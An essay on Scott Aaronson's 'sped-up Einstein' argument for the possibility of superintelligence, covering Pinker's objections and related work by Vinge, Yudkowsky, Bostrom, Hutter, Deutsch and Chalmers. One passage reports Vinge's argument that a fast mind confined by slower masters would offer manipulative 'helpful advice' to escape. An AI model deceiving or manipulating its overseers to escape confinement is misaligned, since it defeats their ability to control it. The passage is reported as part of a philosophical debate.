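# The sped-up Einstein: a thought experiment about superintelligence and the arguments against it

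## What is the sped-up Einstein, and what was it meant to show?

The sped-up Einstein is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, put it forward in June 2022 in a public debate with Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard. They were arguing about "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Pinker thought the concept was incoherent. Aaronson answered that nearly everybody would call the sped-up Einstein superintelligent, and that this one example was enough to show that the word describes something possible.

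A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a living brain the emulation thinks; Aaronson uses 1,000. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it. At a factor of 1,000, an emulation lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, or one subjective year in about 8 hours and 46 minutes.

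### Pinker's opening claim

The debate started in a round of emails about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. The correspondents wanted to know how far such models would get if their makers just kept enlarging them. Aaronson says that Pinker, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were struck more by the model's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were struck more by its abilities. Pinker wrote up his view as an essay, and Aaronson offered to host it on his blog. Aaronson posted it on 27 June 2022 (*Archive for June, 2022*), together with his own reply and Pinker's answer, under the title *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022).

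In his essay, Pinker considered a question from cognitive science, whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and one from engineering, whether larger models of the same kind will lead to "artificial general intelligence." He doubted that the second question was well posed, because he considered "general intelligence" a meaningless concept. Most accounts of it, he wrote, are either circular or mystical. Defining it as being smarter than humans in every way is circular, since "smarter" is the word that needs explaining. The mystical accounts treat it as a sort of omniscience that can solve any problem.

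Pinker's own definition of intelligence was "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition, behaviour can be called intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. A basketball strategy may be clever for a team that wants to win but stupid for one that wants to lose, and clever under professional rules but stupid under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to keep producing "better and better gadgets" without ever arriving at an all-purpose superior mind. He also wondered why anyone would want to copy human intelligence in a machine when they could build the best possible translator or the best possible machine for emptying dishwashers, and not care whether either could do the other's job.

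### The scenario

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone superintelligence, but he did not think he needed one. He offered an existence proof, describing one instance of superintelligence to argue that it is possible. He made no claim about how or when it would come about.

The sped-up Einstein is an AI that says whatever Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. It starts with all the information about physics that Einstein had in 1904. In Aaronson's telling, it discovers special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If its owners leave it on for a year, it thinks whatever Einstein would have thought in a millennium "in peak mental condition".

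The arithmetic is correct. Einstein published special relativity in the middle of 1905. If we count from some point in 1904, he needed about six to eighteen months, which at a factor of 1,000 becomes about four to thirteen hours. General relativity followed at the end of 1915, about ten years later, and ten years divided by 1,000 is 3.65 days. The calculation assumes that everything Einstein did in those years, including reading and talking with other people, speeds up along with his thinking.

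Aaronson suggested that the program could, for example, simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He knew that nobody has the data to do this. The pathologist who took the brain from the hospital used warm formaldehyde, and Aaronson remarked that cold formaldehyde might have preserved its detailed structure. He said the missing data didn't matter to an argument about what is possible in principle. In the comments under the post, he accepted that a full simulation would presumably also have to include the brain's chemistry, the glands, the rest of the body and some of its surroundings. "It sounds horrendous," he wrote, but he left it to his opponents to show that any of this needs something no computer could supply.

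Aaronson proposed giving the emulation a comfortable simulated study and a line to the human physicists outside. It can suggest experiments to them but then has to wait. If a colleague takes one minute to answer a question, the emulation waits nearly seventeen subjective hours, and if the answer takes a day, it waits 2.7 subjective years. Aaronson offered the consolation that this Einstein never ages.

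One commenter, James Cross, objected that the physics of 1904 would not be enough input. At sixteen, Einstein had imagined being carried along at the speed of light in front of a mirror and wondered whether he would still see his face in it. Cross argued that a person needs a body and some experience of mirrors to imagine this. Aaronson replied that a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein would necessarily be able to imagine it too. That seems right, since a copy of the adult brain would include the boy's memories. The reply would not hold for a program that had only read the physics journals, so Aaronson's summary of the input should include Einstein's brain as it was in 1904 as well as the physics of that year.

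### The argument in steps

Aaronson did not number his premises. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program could reproduce the thinking of a particular brain, Einstein's included.
2. What a computer can run, it can run faster, so some possible computer could run the emulation at a factor of 1,000.
3. A mind that said whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times sooner, would plainly count as superintelligent.
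4. Therefore superintelligence is possible.
5. Therefore the question of whether anyone will achieve it is one of engineering, and no longer one of philosophy.

The first premise is the computational theory of mind. Aaronson assumed that Pinker shared it, and Pinker's answer does not dispute it. With this premise, Aaronson does not need a theory of intelligence, because someone could run a faithful copy of Einstein's brain without knowing what had made Einstein a genius. In the first comment, Aaronson explained that he used Einstein as the example because Einstein had existed. If he had instead imagined an AI that was better than Einstein at finding theories, a critic might have denied that such a thing could exist.

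Aaronson saw only one way to reject the first premise, which was to hold, with the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, that the brain draws on physical processes no computer can reproduce. Otherwise, he argued, readers must concede that a superintelligent program is possible in principle. "There is no third option," he wrote, but Pinker took one by accepting the first two premises and denying the third.

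The fullest defence of premise two is *Einstein-Years* (2022), which the physicist and blogger 4gravitons published four days after the debate. It bases the premise on two traits of technology. People who know how to build a thing can build more of it, and with more resources they can usually build a bigger one. So if engineers can make a computer do something, they can make it do that thing faster, even if they start from a poor method. 4gravitons had doubts about what a lone Einstein would achieve with the extra time, but thought the argument would still work with a simulated population of scientists.

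This supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Adding machines gives more Einsteins, not a faster one. The emulation would have to run 1,000 times as fast as a living brain, but the first one might well run slower than the brain it copies. Whether a computer could close that gap depends on what hardware physics allows and how much detail the simulation needs. The premise may be true, but it is a claim about the physical world and does not follow from the first premise.

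The third premise is a judgement about how to use a word. Aaronson thought that "pretty much any of us" would make it. It is also where most of the disagreement sits, because Bostrom's definition speaks of virtually all domains and Einstein's gift was for physics. (Bostrom has a separate name, speed superintelligence, for a system that does all a human intellect can do, only much faster.)

### From one Einstein to a world of them

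Aaronson then added AI versions of John von Neumann, Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Steven Pinker to the single emulation, each a thousand times faster than the original and able to work with thousands of copies of itself and of the others. He suggested that these minds would quickly become "the predominant intellectual force on earth", leaving the original humans with little to do but understand the results and put them into practice. The humans' relation to the new minds, he wrote, would partly resemble that of chimpanzees to people.

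This claim is much stronger than the existence proof, and a reader can accept one without the other. The existence proof requires only one emulation, at any price and any date. Someone who believes that running an emulation will always cost more than employing a thousand human physicists can accept steps 1 to 5 and still expect no practical consequences. The claim about the world's main intellectual force requires many affordable emulations, and it requires faster thinking to speed up results by roughly as much.

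Even the stronger claim is only that such minds would dominate if they existed. Aaronson nonetheless linked the two claims by arguing that if readers grant that many such minds would outrun everyone else, this "seems to suffice" to call them superintelligences. So a reader who doubts the scene with many minds has one less reason to accept premise three.

Aaronson attached several limits of his own. The emulations would still have only a limited ability to manipulate the physical world, and they would not pursue arbitrary goals with perfect efficiency. He did not expect anyone to reach human-level AI by slavishly copying brains. Aircraft designers took some inspiration from birds and departed from them wherever it was convenient, and he expected AI researchers to do the same. He gave no date either. He said that one could consistently regard the whole thing as an amusing fantasy that nobody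 would realise for millennia, and hold that all progress in AI up to then had covered 0%, or perhaps 0.00001%, of the distance. The one thing he did predict was that people would know vastly more about the engineering question by the end of the decade. (His own reserve did not last that long: by September 2026, in a post in his blog's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, he was writing that the Singularity, the long-prophesied runaway growth of machine intelligence, had already started.)

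### Pinker's answer

Pinker made six objections, which come down to a line each:

- Nobody is heading that way: no one is mapping Einstein's brain, and current AI does not think as he did, by picturing physical scenes and manipulating equations.
- The example postpones the work of saying what superintelligence is.
- Einstein was brilliant at some things and ordinary or wrong about others, and speed would not change that.
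- A thousandfold speed-up barely dents a search through exponentially many possible theories.
- Experiments and clinical trials run at the world's pace, so scientists who think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster.
- A woolly idea of intelligence as a kind of wonder stuff distracts people who work on AI safety from the dangers of particular systems.

The six objections apply to different parts of the argument, but none applies to the first two premises. The first would matter if Aaronson had said that the AI of 2022 was on its way to an emulated Einstein, but he had said the opposite, and the objection doesn't affect the existence proof. The objections about the missing definition and Einstein's blind spots apply to premise three. Those about search and experiments apply chiefly to the stronger claim, since they concern how much a fast mind would get done.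 Aaronson thought the search objection involved a "switcheroo", because the emulation starts with Einstein's talent for shortcuts and the speed-up is added to it. The last objection is about how people use the word "superintelligence", not whether superintelligence is possible.

Ernest Davis challenged premise three in the comments. He asked readers to imagine a mediocre scientist of 1910, one who rejected relativity and atoms, sped up a thousandfold. Davis thought this scientist would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers, and inferred that speed has little to do with what set Einstein apart. Aaronson conceded that his choice of Einstein might have been unfortunate if it led people to think he believed in the unlimited power of a lone genius. He proposed instead a community of fast thinkers that produces a prize-worthy novel or a publishable computer science paper at each click of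 a button. He asked Davis whether he was claiming that this is impossible, that it is possible but will never happen, or that it might well happen but would not count as superintelligence. If Davis meant the last, Aaronson said, they disagreed only about a choice of words, which did not much interest him.

Davis replied that the words do matter, because calling all of this "intelligence" suggests a single quantity that exceptional people have more of. He saw very little reason to think that the qualities of mind behind Austen's novels had anything in common with those behind Ramanujan's mathematics. Davis seems to be right about this, but the existence proof does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It depends on a list of things the emulations could do, so Aaronson could drop the word and keep the list. He nearly did so a little later in the thread, when he said that the whole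 debate depended on how much power pure intellectual ability has to shape the world.

Pinker and Aaronson returned to the subject the following month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker explained what he had meant by calling superintelligence incoherent. He said that anyone can define the word and could recognise a superintelligence on meeting one, just as anyone can define "perpetual motion machine" or list Superman's powers. But the definition, he argued, comes from human imagination and corresponds to nothing that could physically exist. Aaronson saw this as a big departure from what he had taken Pinker to be saying. To him, "coherent" meant that we could recognise the thing if we saw it, which is true of a perpetual motion machine, even though it cannot exist, but not of a square circle.

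If Pinker's complaint is about what can physically exist, the first two premises matter again, and Superman is a poor comparison. Nobody has ever met a creature with heat vision, whereas the sped-up Einstein combines a brain that did exist with a computer that runs a program quickly. An opponent has to say whether the copying or the speeding up fails, and Pinker did not. In a further reply, which Aaronson quoted in the comments, Pinker turned to costs and incentives and brought up the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that forecasters had promised in the 1960s. He wrote that they almost certainly never will arrive, not because they are physically impossible but because they would be formidably difficult to make and of dubious benefit. That may prove true of emulated physicists as well. It answers the engineering question, which is where Aaronson had wanted to move the argument in the first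 place.

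## Does a mind that is only faster count as a superintelligence?

Aaronson expected almost everyone to call the sped-up Einstein superintelligent. By then, writers had been arguing about fast minds for three decades, and several had used them as examples of what superintelligence is not.

### Vinge's dog

The standard distinction comes from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the Singularity" would follow, a change so abrupt that existing models of the future would no longer apply.

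Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one that merely runs faster. He introduced it to argue that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he reasoned, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be something more than speed, and although he found it hard to say what, the difference seemed to him profound. To convey it, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever give a greatly sped-up dog's mind any human insight.

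Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no. He added in brackets that things might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before running it fast. When Vinge (1993) reworked the paper as *Technological Singularity* for the *Whole Earth Review*, he kept the dog but cut the bracketed remark. It is a pity he cut it, because it attributes the difference between dog and human to how the mind works, while allowing that speed is useful once the wiring is right.

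Vinge also doubted that a fast human mind would last. He thought one sped up a million times would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At Aaronson's factor of 1,000, a few thousand subjective years pass in a few calendar years. Aaronson avoids this problem by stipulating that the mind is "in peak mental condition."

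*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses the dog to argue against the Singularity. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was answering people who reason that silicon is faster than brain tissue and gets faster every year, so runaway machine intelligence must follow. He replied that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and quoted Pinker's 2008 remark that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He added that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. That is a fair point about a machine that starts from nothing, but an emulation of the adult Einstein would already have the experience.

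The dog example is a good argument against the idea that speed can turn any mind into a superintelligence. Dogs have lived alongside people for many thousands of years without showing interest in playing chess, while people went from tally marks to general relativity with brains that changed little. The comparison is imperfect because dogs live their years in parallel and pass on little of what they learn, but lack of time is evidently not what limits them. Ernest Davis makes a similar point about humans with his example of a mediocre scientist.

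Aaronson sped up Einstein, so the dog example applies to his case only by analogy. Perhaps a person stands to some better mind as a dog stands to a person, and then a fast Einstein would also face things he could never understand, however much time he had. This assumes that human minds have such a ceiling, which the dog example cannot establish. Vinge gave speed more credit elsewhere in the same paper. He wrote that humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and he treated that speed-up as enough to begin a new era. But people gained this speed through a new way of searching rather than by running evolution faster, so their case is closer to that of the rewired dog.

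### The halving series

A mind that is only faster might still matter a great deal if it could make itself even faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, built an argument on this idea at seventeen in *Staring Into The Singularity*. He announced it in November 1996 on the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, because researchers need two years of work to double it. Now suppose that computers become as capable as those researchers and take over the job. They still need two years of work, but these are now subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, then six weeks. The times add up to a finite total:

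2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At a time t years after the machines take over, they run at 4/(4 − t) times their original speed, and this grows without limit as t approaches 4. Most of the action comes at the very end:

| Doublings completed | Speed-up factor | Subjective years of research | Calendar time left in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 6½ weeks |
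| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2 minutes |

The machines would pass Aaronson's factor of 1,000 after twenty subjective years of research, about a day and a half before the series ends.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called this the most compelling kind of argument for a singularity and credited the underlying law to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed six future milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines with capacities well beyond those of a single human. He put dates and prices on some of them. For example, he expected the hardware for a machine near human level, one of the later milestones, to cost about $100,000 by 2005. He argued that once machines could match the whole community of computer scientists, they would set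 the pace of further progress in computing.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning at once. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power does not equal smartness, and asked for an argument that each doubling would keep taking two subjective years. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, returned to the second point, observing that over the previous half century doubling times had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. He did not expect progress to go twice as fast if the number of researchers doubled the next year. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, disputed Yudkowsky's assumption that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the past doublings, because engineers had always used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. If Sullivan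 was right, the steady rate of progress already included growing help from computers, which suggests that each doubling was harder than the last.

If each doubling takes r times as much research as the one before, it takes r/2 times as much calendar time. Yudkowsky's series is the case r = 1. If r is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the series still ends, but after eight years instead of four. At r = 2 the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so each doubling takes two years, as it did before the machines took over the research. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. The explosion therefore depends on each doubling needing less than twice the research of the previous one, and this calculation leaves out the time that factories and experiments take.

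Yudkowsky did not defend the series for long. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, his answer to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) said that it illustrated positive feedback and did not describe "a plausible situation". Above all, he said, it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed". Hanson (1998) replied that it was still by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages. In the comments under Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he granted that feedback does not guarantee an explosion, since with sublinear returns the version with feedback is slower than the original. On his website, Yudkowsky now describes everything he wrote up to 2002 as "completely obsolete".

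Even if every assumption held, the series would produce only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. After four years the machines would be extremely fast but otherwise equal to human hardware engineers. The series also has to start with a mind that can already do the research, because a dog could not design a chip at any speed.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom counts a mind that is only faster as a "speed superintelligence", one of three forms of superintelligence. Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects organised so well that together they vastly outperform any existing thinking system. Quality superintelligence is a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter, which is roughly what Vinge meant by "strong".

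Bostrom's earlier article *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used a narrower definition. It excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. Bostrom remarked that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The article also required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A sped-up Einstein would have trouble meeting this standard, because Einstein was nowhere near the best in most fields.

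Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence, quoted by the blogger Milan in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are right if the thesis needs no laboratory work: five years divided by 10,000 is a little under four and a half hours, and a thousand years divided by a million is a little under nine. Bostrom adds that if a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would see it sink towards the carpet over several hours, and would have time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. That estimate is somewhat high, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one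 metre, which is an hour and a quarter of subjective time.

Bostrom compared the three forms of superintelligence by their direct reach, which is what a system can do itself, and their indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something else. He gave no firm ranking of their direct reaches. A fast mind would be best at long chains of steps that must be done in order, and a collective would be best at work that divides into parts. He thought quality superintelligence would be, in a vague sense, the most capable, because it could solve problems that for practical purposes lie beyond the direct reach of the other two. But he claimed that all three have equal indirect reach, because any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the others.

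If that is correct, it matters much less whether speed alone counts as superintelligence. A fast Einstein who could not reach a better mind's insights could work on building such a mind, and would finish sooner than an ordinary team. A fast dog cannot build a quality superintelligence, but it is not a counterexample to Bostrom, because his definition of speed superintelligence requires a system that can do everything a human intellect can do.

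The dog analogy still applies, because Bostrom's argument assumes that people are capable of designing a much better mind. Perhaps they are as incapable of that as dogs are of designing a person, in which case a thousand years of trying would not help. Bostrom himself noted that if present-day humanity can eventually create any superintelligence, it has the same indirect reach as the three forms of superintelligence. In that case, a fast mind would only create one sooner.

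There is some reason to expect that people could build a mind cleverer than their own. Natural selection produced human minds without any intellect of its own, so a maker need not be as clever as what it makes. Programmers have also written chess programs that play better than any of the programmers do. These examples make it less likely that the dog's predicament applies to all minds, though a chess program is much narrower than the mind Bostrom had in view.

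### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Vinge and Bostrom both treat the meaning of "faster" as obvious. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, asked what would be going faster, and compared with what.

Hutter first imagined a virtual world inhabited by simulated people, whose owners give it more computing power and use it to speed up everything inside equally. The inhabitants' thoughts would come faster, but so would their sunsets and their colleagues' replies, so they would notice no change unless they could see the outside world. It would appear to slow down, and the people in it would seem "slower (but not dumber)", Hutter wrote. If the owners increased the speed along the same kind of curve as in the halving series, an infinite subjective future would fit into a finite amount of outside time, but the inhabitants would still feel no more intelligent.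 Outsiders would watch them speed up beyond comprehension and after that could not detect any further gain in intelligence.

If the owners instead speed up only the mind, it has more time to think between observations. Hutter expected its decisions to become better reasoned. But the mind receives less information per unit of its own time, so its decisions do not become better informed, and there may be a limit to what anyone can achieve by thinking about a fixed set of facts. If the owners speed up only the surroundings, the mind receives more information for each action it takes but has less time to process it.

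Aaronson's scenario is a case where only the mind goes faster, since the physicists outside live at normal speed. Hutter's analysis implies that the emulated Einstein will make good use of what they tell him but won't know any more than they do.

Hutter then asked a question that bears directly on the third premise, which is whether a program is more intelligent than another that gives the same answers to the same inputs more slowly. He left it open and concluded only that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. His own preferred definition, however, implies that the faster program is not more intelligent. With Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Hutter had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it as a number between zero and one, an agent's expected performance averaged over all computable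 environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The agent and its environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. Two agents that give the same answers therefore get the same score regardless of speed, so by this measure an emulation that says whatever Einstein would say is exactly as intelligent as Einstein.

That verdict is hard to accept when other people act while you are thinking. A physicist who finds a theory in four days will have a different career from one who needs ten years. The natural fix is to give both minds the same calendar time for each answer. The fast mind can then think a thousand times longer before it answers, so its answers will often be different and its score can rise. How far it rises depends on the problem and on what the mind does with the extra time (the measured gains from longer thinking come later). In noughts and crosses the score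 doesn't rise at all, because a perfect strategy is easy to find and no player can improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer can work it out, so extra thinking time can still improve a player's game.

Computer Go provides an example of Vinge's rewired dog. In the 1990s, the strongest programs relied so heavily on hand-written knowledge that some of them gained nothing from a faster processor. After programmers switched to Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many random continuations of the game, each doubling of computing power improved the programs' play by a roughly constant amount. Einstein's mind would certainly have benefited from more time, at least for a while, so Aaronson's Einstein is a better subject for the thought experiment than Vinge's dog.

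### The exchange of July 2022

In his second exchange with Aaronson, Pinker compared superintelligence with Superman's powers as part of his answer to the writer Sarah Constantin. She had pointed out that Pinker himself defends general intelligence, or *g*, as a valid measure in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical factor behind this pattern. Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real, it should stop making sense just above the cleverest human.

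Pinker replied that *g* describes differences among people within the narrow range that people occupy. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may well have better suspension and sound systems too, but that correlation does not explain how an engine works, and extrapolating the rating to a "supervehicle" does not help anyone build one. He added that if superintelligence meant a sky-high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits better than any human. He said that this ability does not help to cure cancer. He also thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3.

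This argument is persuasive about IQ tests, but it doesn't weaken the sped-up Einstein example, which relies on his theories in physics rather than test scores. Pinker's own description of *g* also gives the other side some support. He called it probably a global measure of neural fitness, reflecting among other things the speed of neural transmission. If so, some people think better than others partly because their brains work faster. That would not justify extrapolating to a thousandfold speedup, but it makes it harder to treat speed and intelligence as unrelated.

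Pinker used the superpowers comparison to explain why he expected thinking machines to rely on many separate methods, with no general quantity to scale up. Machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays each use their own technology, and no single physiology called "superpower" lies behind them all. Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the digital computer and asks why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages to friends and do difficult sums. Combining these abilities would have seemed as arbitrary as combining flight with heat vision, yet the computer has them all because it can follow any program. The example does not prove that intelligence has a similar common core, but it does show that a miscellaneous list of powers is no evidence against one.

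Aaronson also changed his claim. In June he had argued that speed was enough, but he now said he meant a mind whose insight would exceed John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded that of ordinary people, not merely one with better memory or faster calculation. This is Bostrom's quality superintelligence rather than a sped-up copy of a person. If Pinker granted that people could recognise such a mind, the remaining dispute was over whether it could physically exist. Aaronson appealed to evolution to argue that it could. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply had all restricted the size of the human brain, and natural selection had never rewarded a talent for algebraic number theory. He asked why such an organ should be anywhere near the limit of what is possible.

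It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the highest possible, but this argument shows only that there is probably some room above the human level, not how much. Whales and elephants escaped several of the limits on the human brain and have larger brains than people, but they have not developed advanced mathematics. Hutter agreed that there are no good arguments for placing humans near the top of the scale, though he could not rule out that they are already close to being the best possible pursuers of goals. Walsh saw no evidence that human intelligence is close to a limit, and little evidence that the limit is far above it.

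### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human minds are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, machines could surpass them only in speed and memory.

Deutsch starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so two such machines differ only in speed and memory. He holds that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing in the same way. A creature either has it completely or lacks it, as he believes other animals do. If a superior being could understand some truth about the world that people never could, he argued, then part of the world would be beyond explanation from the human point of view, and he saw no more reason to believe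 that than to believe in the supernatural. When people fall behind for lack of speed or memory, they can make up the difference with technology.

If he is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity does not exist, and we can't draw conclusions about people from the dog, because the only gap between kinds of minds lies between dogs and people. The sped-up Einstein, given enough extra memory, would then be as superior to ordinary people as any mind could be.

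The argument is weakest where it moves from computers to people. General-purpose computers can provably all run the same programs, but the claim that a human mind can reach every explanation is a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that people have understood a great many things so far. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't tell us how much time or effort an explanation would take. Someone could in principle follow the workings of a vastly better mind with pencil and paper, one operation at a time. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the better mind needed only that many, an emulated Einstein running a thousand times faster than a human, and carrying out one operation per subjective second, would take about 32,000 calendar years to reproduce one second of its thought.

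Deutsch has a good reply to this, which is that understanding a result does not require retracing the thinking behind it. Students learn general relativity in a term or two, though Einstein took ten years to find it. But those students would not have found it in a term, and the sped-up Einstein is supposed to find new theories. A mind with better methods of discovery might need a day for a problem that would take Einstein a million years. An emulation of Einstein running 1,000 times faster would still need a thousand calendar years. Deutsch could count that gap as a difference in speed, and Vinge could count it as a difference in kind.

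## Could a computer do what a human brain does?

The discussion of fast minds so far assumes that a computer can do a person's thinking at some speed. Aaronson's first premise was the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation. On this view, the brain takes in information, transforms it step by step and produces behaviour, and any other machine that carried out the same steps would be thinking too. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a broader claim. It holds that a computer can simulate every physical process as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. "Computer" here means a Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that Alan Turing described in 1936, which can run any program that a modern computer can.

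The sped-up Einstein depends only on the second claim. A stomach does not compute anything, but a program can still calculate what it would do with a meal. Likewise, if the brain is a physical system and the thesis is true, some program can calculate what Einstein's brain would do, including what it would make his hand write. A critic who denies that thinking is computation still has to explain why the simulated hand would write something different from the real one.

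Nobody has proved the physical Church–Turing thesis, but known physics gives no reason to doubt it. Aaronson (2013) observed in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a quantum computer could apparently simulate the whole universe efficiently. An ordinary computer can do whatever a quantum computer can, though it may take vastly longer. In comments from 2022, Aaronson said that a new theory might persuade him the thesis was false. The theory would need to make novel predictions, pass its tests and also predict uncomputable phenomena, and its predictions about those phenomena would need to be right in the special cases that people could check.

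Aaronson had good reason to assume that Pinker shared the premise. Pinker had defined intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal, and by "use information" he meant performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. He also wanted to define intelligence by "mechanism rather than magic". Given that definition, he could hardly claim that Einstein's brain did something no computer could do.

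### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for the premise more formally. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, and argues as follows.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something intervenes, there will be AI before long.

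"Before long" means within centuries, and disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention might intervene. The emulation has to copy the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. This is a looser standard than the one in Aaronson's thought experiment, in which the program outputs whatever Einstein would say.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He gives two grounds for the second premise. The first is again the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. Only the second bears on whether anyone will emulate a brain,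 and it is the weaker ground, because steady progress can stop before it reaches that point. Aaronson doesn't need it, because he claimed only that an emulation is possible. The third premise is close to true by definition, because an emulation that behaves much as people do fits Chalmers's definition of AI.

The argument supports only human-level machine intelligence. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so running the emulation faster would not make it more intelligent. Simulating the brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either. He expects emulations to help people find other methods that would exceed human intelligence.

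Critics have attacked each premise. An objection might show that the program would not behave like Einstein, would not be conscious, or would not be the same person as Einstein. Only the first would stop it from producing the theory of relativity.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, concluded that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. In Aaronson's account of their reasoning, a machine M judges mathematical statements, never makes a mistake, and sometimes answers "I don't know". Anyone who has M's program can construct a mathematical statement that amounts to "M will never affirm this statement". If M affirmed it, the statement would be false and M would have made a mistake. So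 M never affirms it, which makes it true. People can see that it is true even though M can never affirm it, so, the argument goes, people are not machines like M.

One standard reply is that no human mathematician is infallible, so it is unfair to require the machine to be. A second is that a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that M never errs, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. A third is that the same trick works on people. Penrose could not affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement" without contradicting himself, although another person or a computer easily could. The first reply is enough for the sped-up Einstein, because an emulation would make mistakes, as Einstein did, and Gödel's theorem puts no limit on what a fallible machine can discover.

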